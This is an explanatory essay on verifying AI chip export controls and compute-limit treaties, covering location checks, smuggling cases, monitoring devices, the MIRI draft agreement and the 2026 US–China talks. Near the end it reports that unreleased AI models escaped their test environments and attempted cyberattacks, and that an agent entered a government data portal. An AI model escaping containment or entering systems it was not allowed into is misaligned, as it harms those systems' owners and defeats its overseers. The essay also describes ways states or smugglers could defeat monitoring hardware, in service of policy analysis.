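No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It relies on "landmark servers" at known locations and on the ability of modern AI chips to prove their identity cryptographically. A typical check has three steps:

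1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.

The time then sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose that a chip should be in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its signed reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,200 km, or 600 km each way. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Hainan. (Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in a vacuum, which brings the likely limit down to 400 km.)

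A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close to the server, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply is ambiguous, since it might come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia with a bad connection. Putting a relay next to the server doesn't help the smuggler, because the message still has to travel to the chip for a signature and back. To fake a fast reply, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put a copy of it near the server.

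A simpler way to avoid the test is to disconnect the chip. The server then gets no reply, but it would also get none from a chip that had failed or was still in a warehouse. So either someone has to check in person, or the rules have to treat a long period without replies as a violation.

Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, says the method can identify which country a chip is in. That should be enough for Malaysia, but northern Vietnam would be difficult. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China.

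### Is the technology ready?

Chip companies have opposed the mandate as premature. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The group objects that nobody can validate a system at that scale without first deploying it.

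Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill and has designed chips, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview summarised by the news site Infobae, that when he raised the requirements in technical discussions, the company's representatives said that of course they could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology to track chips was readily available.

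Foster has an interest in the bill's passage, but Nvidia's own products support his claim. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers to monitor their chips. It collects operating data and uses network delays to estimate where each chip is. At first customers could decline to use it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling.

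On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia did not disclose any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company did not give a start date or explain how it would check locations during government audits.

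A company can't easily keep calling a requirement infeasible after imposing much the same one on its customers. A better objection is that the requirement is untested. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, all owned by customers who agreed to install it. Even if they are all recent models, they make up only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. The system can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also monitors the older generation that includes the H100 and H200, but without that check, although engineers have separately demonstrated identity checks on H100s. None of this shows how well the system works when a chip's owner wants to defeat its checks.

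The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says location features could give hackers a new way into the chips. Any extra software that communicates over a network carries some risk of this kind. The Action Fund replies that AI chips already transmit a lot of data about their temperature and power use, so a location check would add little. How much risk it adds will depend on the design. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department avoid the problem by accepting inspections or company declarations instead of signals, but MIT Technology Review judges that these would be easier to evade. Signals were also the cheapest option in a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Infobae.

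### How many chips have gone missing

Export controls already give sellers a reason to know where their chips go, so the amount of smuggling is some indication of how well the present system tracks them. Grunewald says smugglers usually import chips legally into Malaysia or another third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

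Several of the published figures come from investigations of particular routes. C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarises the results. Others come from criminal cases, including one described in Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* and another in *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian report.

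| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes, 2022 to 2025 | Transactions identified by C4ADS |
| $160 million or more | H100s and H200s relabelled with a fictional brand in US warehouses | Criminal case with one guilty plea by December 2025 |
| $1 billion | Nvidia chips that reached China in three months | Financial Times investigation, reported by Transformer |
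| About $2.5 billion | Servers that people linked to the manufacturer Super Micro allegedly sent to China | Prosecutors' allegation |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake, because the same chips may appear in more than one row and some of the cases have not reached a verdict. The rows also leave out any smuggling that nobody has noticed. At $25,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 100,000 H100s, though the real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. 100,000 H100s would be a tiny share of the world's stock, but enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days.

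Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 1 December 2026 he conceded under oath that some chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, whose account appears in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Even if Nvidia is right that the total is relatively small, a treaty inspectorate would want to know where the chips are, and Nvidia changed its position only after years of outside investigation.

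### Megaspeed

The most closely watched case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and an investigation in October 2025 claimed that it had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. American agents, working with Singapore's police, then inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since taken over the investigation, which is now criminal. The two departments confirmed this in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor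 export violations*. They said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

Even the "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips.

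Nvidia says it has a complete count of the chips, while the US government is still trying to find out whether some of them went to China. There is still no public answer after more than two years of investigation, with access to the seller's records and a visit to the buyer. If each chip had sent a signed reply every day, investigators might have had an answer quickly, or at least a list of the chips that had stopped replying. The case supports the bill whether or not Megaspeed turns out to have smuggled anything.

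The bill would still be a poor basis for a treaty. It would help the US government track American chips abroad, but it would give China no way to count chips in the United States, where the largest data centres are. It would not cover Huawei's chips either. Treaty members would need to apply the same checks to everyone's chips, including their own, and agree on who ran the servers.

### From where a chip is to what it does

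A location check can't show who is using a chip. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Other Chinese buyers had licences for the same model, so confirming that an H200 was in China would not show whether its owner was allowed to have it.

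Renting causes the same difficulty, because the chip never moves. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the Commerce Department's November rule means a data-centre operator may need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. To enforce this, officials need to see the operator's customer records and find out who is behind a customer that uses a shell company.

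Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make the chip verify the licence before connecting. Unlike the Chip Security Act, the bill would give governments a way to stop a diverted chip from being used, though someone could still use a licensed chip to train a forbidden model.

A treaty that allows medical research and bans large training runs needs evidence about the computation itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, sets out six largely independent ways to get this evidence for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people.

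A chip could be built to keep a signed record of the programs it ran, or to save fingerprints of the weights in its memory as Shavit proposed. This would be cheap once the chips existed, since nobody would have to install anything. But the country that designed the chip and the country that owned it would each have reason to distrust the records, because the designer would know the chip's weaknesses best and the owner could spend months trying to break into it.

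Separate devices avoid some of this distrust, because the parties could design and build them together. One type taps the network cables and records the data passing between chips. A large training run produces constant traffic, which looks different from the traffic of thousands of chips each answering users' questions. The other type measures physical signals such as power consumption. It reveals less about the computation, but it can show that a chip was busy when its owner reported it idle.

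Whistleblower programmes are one of the approaches based on people. A secret project with thousands of chips needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it. Whistleblowers can reveal a data centre that the government never declared, which a device attached to declared chips cannot do. They are least dependable in countries that punish disclosure severely, and a treaty can't guarantee that anyone will come forward.

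Several imperfect methods can work well together. If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. Real methods would not be fully independent, because a government that controls a data centre can tamper with the devices and threaten the staff at the same time. Baker and co-authors acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

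### Checking the work in a shared data centre

The records from monitoring devices would contain valuable secrets. A developer won't give its weights and training data to a rival government, but the rival can't rely on the developer to check its own records. A proposal from the University of Oxford would combine monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides trust.

Such a system could work much like an audit. Devices on the network would record the traffic and seal the record so that nobody could alter it later. The developer would declare the code and data it had used. Inspectors would pick short segments of the work at random, and the shared data centre would rerun them to check whether the declared code and data gave the recorded results. Only the result of this check would leave the data centre. Both sides would have inspected its machines, and neither could take data out alone.

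Random sampling makes this affordable. If 1% of the segments were false, checking 300 of them would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Rerunning 1% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 39 days. The shared data centre could therefore be much smaller than the ones it checked. Two chips can get slightly different answers from the same calculation because they round numbers in a different order, so the inspectors would need to allow for small differences without leaving room for cheating.

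The larger difficulty is that the shared data centre can check only what the devices recorded. If a developer ran a cable around a device or used an undeclared building, the sample would contain no sign of it. Inspectors would have to visit each site to check that the devices covered every connection, and return often enough to catch later changes.

### What inspectors could check now

The claims that a government might make about its chips differ widely in how easily inspectors could check them:

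| Claim | How inspectors could check it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| This is the chip on the register | Serial number, or a cryptographic signature | Available for recent Nvidia chips |
| The chip is not in a distant country | Signed replies to nearby servers | Demonstrated, but not against smugglers at scale |
| This building contains 10,000 chips | A physical count | Available now, with inspectors on site |
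| The chips are switched off | Inspection of the power supply | Available now, with inspectors on site |
| Only approved customers use the chips | Audit of contracts and user accounts | Possible now, but depends on honest records |
| The chips are not training a forbidden model | Built-in records, or monitoring devices and reruns | Probably years of development |
| There are no other chips | Factory records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Partly available, never certain |

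For the next few years, a treaty could rely on counts and locations of chips but not on detailed knowledge of what each chip computes, so simple limits would be easier to enforce. Inspectors could use existing methods to enforce a cap on the number of chips or a rule that certain data centres stay switched off. To enforce a rule that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones, they would for now have to put people inside it and trust much of what the operator showed them.

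More money might shorten the wait for monitoring devices, but testing them will take time regardless. Smugglers want to resell chips at a profit, so a device that makes reselling expensive may be enough to deter them. But a government that wanted to hide a training run could assign its best engineers and intelligence services to defeat the device, and could practise on copies in private. Nobody has yet shown that any monitoring device can withstand a determined state.

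## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence: chip limits joined to research limits

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would limit both chips and AI research. They think a *superintelligence*, an AI much better than people at every mental task, could kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to make one safe. Their agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable until somebody does, which they say could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models. The draft covers research because Scher and his colleagues expect better algorithms to undermine any limit on chips alone.

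### A council of two

The United States and China would lead the agreement. The authors estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only those two countries paused. They therefore want the two governments to start the agreement and then bring in nearly everyone else, with sanctions if necessary.

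At first the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, and both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency its director could immediately change the training thresholds or the definition of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same articles as the MIRI draft, but its council of 15 countries usually decides by majority. This matters most for surprise inspections. A majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspicious site in China or the United States, while under the MIRI draft either country could block one on its own territory.

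### What developers could still train

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 FLOP and the ban | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The main ban starts at less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. The threshold is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. The separate limit on further training covers models made before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could try to stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

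The draft also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as a full FLOP, which closes a gap that a FLOP limit can leave. A developer who switches to shorter numbers finishes sooner but is still allowed the same number of operations.

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing, at the data centre, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities. So a Chinese official could stop a fairly small training run by an American company, and vice versa. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and some of these could exceed the 10^24 limit.

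### Rounding up the chips

Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a data centre that its government had declared and inspectors could visit. The same rule would apply to any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips would count as one set if they were in the same place, had fast links between them, or worked on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

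The authors chose 16 partly because so few chips take a long time to break the training limit. An appendix gives dates by which inspectors should be monitoring clusters of each size:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which the authors call optimistic. At each size in the table, inspectors would be due just before a developer could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. The largest data centres are an exception, since 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in under three hours.

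The treaty text would give governments 120 days to find, register and move every cluster above the limit, including the small ones, which would take two years according to the appendix. The longer estimate is more believable. According to the paper, intelligence services can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they can find clusters of 1,000, and anything under 100 would likely be quite difficult to find.

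To find chips, governments would start with compulsory declarations and the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. They would also check places that use a lot of electricity for other reasons, such as aluminium smelters, and inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure nobody had turned it into a data centre. Police could pose as buyers to catch people trading undeclared chips. Smuggled chips would be a particular problem, because by the paper's estimate between 100,000 and a million H100s have already reached China illegally.

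### One chip's journey

New chips would be easier to track, since inspectors could follow them from the start. If TSMC made the main die of an AI chip in Taiwan, inspectors would follow it through packaging, where memory is added, and then through testing and assembly into a server. China's claim to Taiwan would make it awkward for Taiwan to sign a treaty, but Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and the paper suggests copying that arrangement. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

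A cloud company in a member country then buys the server. The technical body would normally approve this sale but refuse one to a country outside the agreement. It would need 14 days' notice of the delivery, and inspectors could watch the move. When the chip reached a declared data centre, the government would add its serial number to a register updated at least every 90 days.

In the data centre, the chip could run a chatbot that existed before the agreement. The draft agreement would keep inspectors on site because present methods of remote monitoring might not hold up against a government. Inspectors might also require slow network cables, which would hamper a large training run but have little effect on the chatbot. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

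If the chip broke, the register would keep counting it as a working chip until inspectors had certified its destruction.

### Why the authors added research

An earlier plan for an international moratorium, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), relied on a cap on compute. It acknowledged that such a cap might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper to build, and proposed keeping the monitoring flexible in response. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some advances don't depend on large amounts of compute, so even perfectly enforced hardware controls would not stop language models from improving.

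Scher and colleagues worry about three kinds of algorithmic progress. The first is steady improvement, which by their estimate cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, the largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would have to shrink at the same rate. The second is a sudden jump, which is harder to plan for. According to a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The third is that someone might develop a different kind of AI that needs few chips. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods are possible.

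The draft would therefore restrict research on:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- training spread over many separate sites, or designed to evade the thresholds;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

These restrictions would also apply to methods outside machine learning if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They would cover better chips partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

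Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The technical body would sort everything else into research that governments must monitor and research that they must forbid. A government could not fund forbidden research, publish it or allow anyone to teach it. The boundary between applied research and the rest would cause many disputes, because a better way to train a model on medical scans may also improve the training of general models.

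### Training across scattered machines

Large training runs normally use one data centre because the chips must constantly exchange results. In *distributed training*, groups of chips work independently for longer and send each other less data, so the groups can be in different towns or countries.

Splitting a large computation across several small clusters could defeat the limit on cluster size. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Eight such clusters, which would together cost about $4 million, could do it in three months if they lost no time sending data. The agreement would treat them as a single illegal cluster because they were working on the same task, but inspectors would have little reason to visit eight small server rooms.

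The memory limit is meant to make distributed training harder, because each site usually needs room for a complete copy of the model during training, so less memory means a smaller model. The version of the agreement that accompanies the book has no memory limit. In the 2026 paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests other defences if memory limits fail, such as lowering the cap on cluster size or having internet providers check for suspicious traffic. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and a competent government might be able to disguise the traffic. Leading AI companies are still publishing research on distributed training.

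### Finding forbidden research

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk companies. An unfamiliar method in the code of a training run in the monitored range could also reveal forbidden research.

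The authors think this is feasible because few people can improve the best models. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments have tracked similar specialists before. An international centre founded in 1994 paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, to keep them from helping other countries build weapons.

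A secret project with hundreds of these researchers would probably attract attention, but a small one might not. The draft acknowledges that an attempt to invent a different kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher described the proposed methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure they would work.

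### The encryption precedent

The US government has tried to control software research before. Until 1996 it classed encryption as a military technology, which let it restrict how private companies and researchers developed and shared encryption. Over the decades it also imposed secrecy orders on hundreds of encryption-related patent applications.

One challenge to the controls, *Bernstein v. United States*, reached a federal appeals court. Scher points out that the ruling was later withdrawn and has little force as a precedent, though people often cite the case as proof that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The courts have also never settled whether the government may declare nuclear research secret from the moment of discovery. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could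 rule.

Encryption is a discouraging precedent for the draft, because good encryption spread despite American restrictions. Anyone with a copy of the program could run it on an ordinary computer, and American rules did not bind foreign programmers. The draft would have two advantages, since both leading AI powers would enforce the ban and a stolen training method would be of limited use to someone without many chips. But the second advantage weakens as methods improve, and if a dangerous model ever needed only an ordinary computer, AI would be about as hard to control as encryption was. The draft would also have to prevent discoveries, which is harder than restricting the sale or publication of something already known.

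### Enforcement and withdrawal

A government's request for a surprise inspection would need the council's consent, and the inspected country would then have 24 hours to admit inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries that had never joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop when the threat was over, and it could not keep territory.

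The council would review each attack only afterwards. Since its two members, the United States and China, must both agree, either could also block a finding against itself. The risk of attack would give every other country a strong reason to comply, but enforcement between the United States and China would depend mostly on how much each feared the other's AI and army.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Governments rarely accept such terms once they have decided to leave. The authors acknowledge that North Korea quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently shut off each other's clusters.

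### The objections and the authors' answers

One objection to the agreement is that the danger may not be real. The paper argues in reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller risks from nuclear power. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions, and nobody has a reliable way to test them. The argument persuades only people who think the risk is at least a few per cent and that a long halt would reduce it.

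The authors agree that the world would lose some of the benefits of AI. Existing models would keep running and narrow research would continue, but any medical discovery that required a more capable general model would have to wait. The industry would also resist. Scher compares the plan with the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Sales and stock-market value aren't directly comparable, but the AI industry clearly has far more to lose.

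**A ban on research would harm science and free speech.** Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as necessary. They point to existing limits on nuclear and weapons research, which show that governments can pass such laws. But AI research is much more widespread and has many more harmless uses.

**The enforcers would have too much power.** The authors answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. This is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't justify a council of two. Other countries would have to accept inspections and possible air strikes without a vote on the rules. The 15-member council in the book's version would be fairer, but slower to respond to a sudden advance.

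Some AI companies hope to use AI itself to work out how to make more advanced AI safe, which might take only a short pause. The authors think early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable to trust with it. They add that governments could always end a long halt early, though the authors would first want to see years of success in solving safety problems, along with protection against misuse.

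**The plan may be too lenient.** Under the draft, a country that left the treaty could seize working data centres and start training at once. If the world instead destroyed its AI chips and chip factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The authors accept the risk of a quick restart so that people can keep using existing AI.

### What would defeat the agreement

*The Closing Window* examines what could make a regime of this kind unworkable before governments decide they want one. Barnett lists 15 developments and rates how hard each would be to undo:

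| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or much greater use of inference; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of a model that can run and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chips; distributed training; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
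| Reversible | Cheating on hardware monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Most of them reflect the fact that governments can change a policy or replace a faulty monitoring device, but cannot make people forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models includes any that could do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor. If one got out, the limit of 16 H100s would be far too high, because the largest openly available models already fit in the memory of a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft can allow such clusters only because it treats existing models as safe.

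New chips are easier to track than old ones because they all come from a few factories. Chips already sold may have changed hands several times, and smuggled ones may have left no sales records. A way of making chips without huge factories would make new chips harder to track, but new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett recommends that governments keep the supply chain concentrated and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, neither of which requires a halt to AI development.

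### If the research limits failed

Suppose that 16 H100-equivalents is exactly the right limit on the day the agreement starts, and that researchers keep improving their methods anyway. To prevent the same capabilities, governments would have to lower the limit like this:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until it falls below one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
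| 3× | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 0.27 | 0.004 | 8 months |

The real limits would probably last longer because the authors set them below the level they consider dangerous, though nobody knows how large that margin is. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Once the limit fell below a single H100, governments would have to start monitoring people's own computers. The authors doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

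A research ban would help a lot even if some people evaded it. If it slowed the yearly gain from 3× to 1.5×, the limit would take almost seven years to fall below one H100. Most researchers want legal jobs, and a ban on publication would keep many discoveries from spreading. But the chip limits would do little to enforce the research ban. Barnett's 2025 survey of 36 innovations found that about half were possible on eight H100s, and the draft would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring.

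The research limits also depend on people doing the research. If AI systems could do it instead, interviews with a few thousand scientists would reveal little. Inspectors would have to check what every chip capable of running such a system was doing, including chips in the small clusters the draft does not cover.

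## The US–China talks of 2026 and the terms of a chip limit

The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China agreeing to lead it. The two governments held official talks about AI in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. None of the terms they announced limits chips or compute. If they ever negotiate a chip limit, they will have to settle how many chips each may keep, and the United States has roughly five times as many as China.

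### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. These are the main results for AI:

| Date | Agreed or announced | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet by November | Its agenda beyond that |
| September | A channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
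| November | Human involvement in military decisions | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
| November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Their content and timing |

The White House called the first item the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the White House's title doesn't mean the talks are about the much more capable systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

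The incident channel is a response to events such as an OpenAI agent getting into an Australian government data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

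The two countries already have a hotline for military crises, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned its usefulness. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has decided what to say, which can take days. A channel for AI incidents could face the same delays.

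Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would not give either country the right to test the other's models. At the meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

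Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press briefing on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He also discussed chips, but as a matter of trade, saying he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

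The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit, to be held on 14 and 15 December at a Trump family resort, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Few analysts expect much more than talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, but he still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence. SALT I's standing commission served a similar purpose, though it had an actual limit to supervise.

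### Nuclear-style rules without inspectors

In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed rules for AI that borrow from nuclear arms control. The two security experts had taken part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Reuters described their proposals in an article that The Straits Times ran as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

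Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy.

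The proposals that Reuters describes are closer to the Cold War arrangements for avoiding accidental war than to a limit on the size of an arsenal. They include no inspectors to monitor chips and large data centres as the IAEA monitors uranium, although "nuclear-style" could suggest that. Counting chips wouldn't help to enforce the proposals, since an AI system that attacks a nuclear command network might need very few chips.

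Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, because its foreign ministry's arms control department also covers AI, while in the US several agencies share responsibility for it.

### A slower pace, and what a chip freeze would do to it

Some of the pressure for a limit comes from the AI companies. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced models, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out three steps, none of which is itself a limit on hardware. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate globally.

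An agreement on pace needs some way to measure it, however, and chips are one candidate. Suppose that developers' computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in the year to mid-2026, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. Together these make a developer's chips go 7.8 times as far each year:

2.6 × 3 = 7.8

That is a doubling about every four months. If a treaty froze the number of chips, counted in H100-equivalents, only the threefold gain from better methods would remain, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months. So a freeze would roughly halve the pace. The slowdown might be greater if researchers ran short of chips for experiments, or smaller if companies moved chips from serving users to training.

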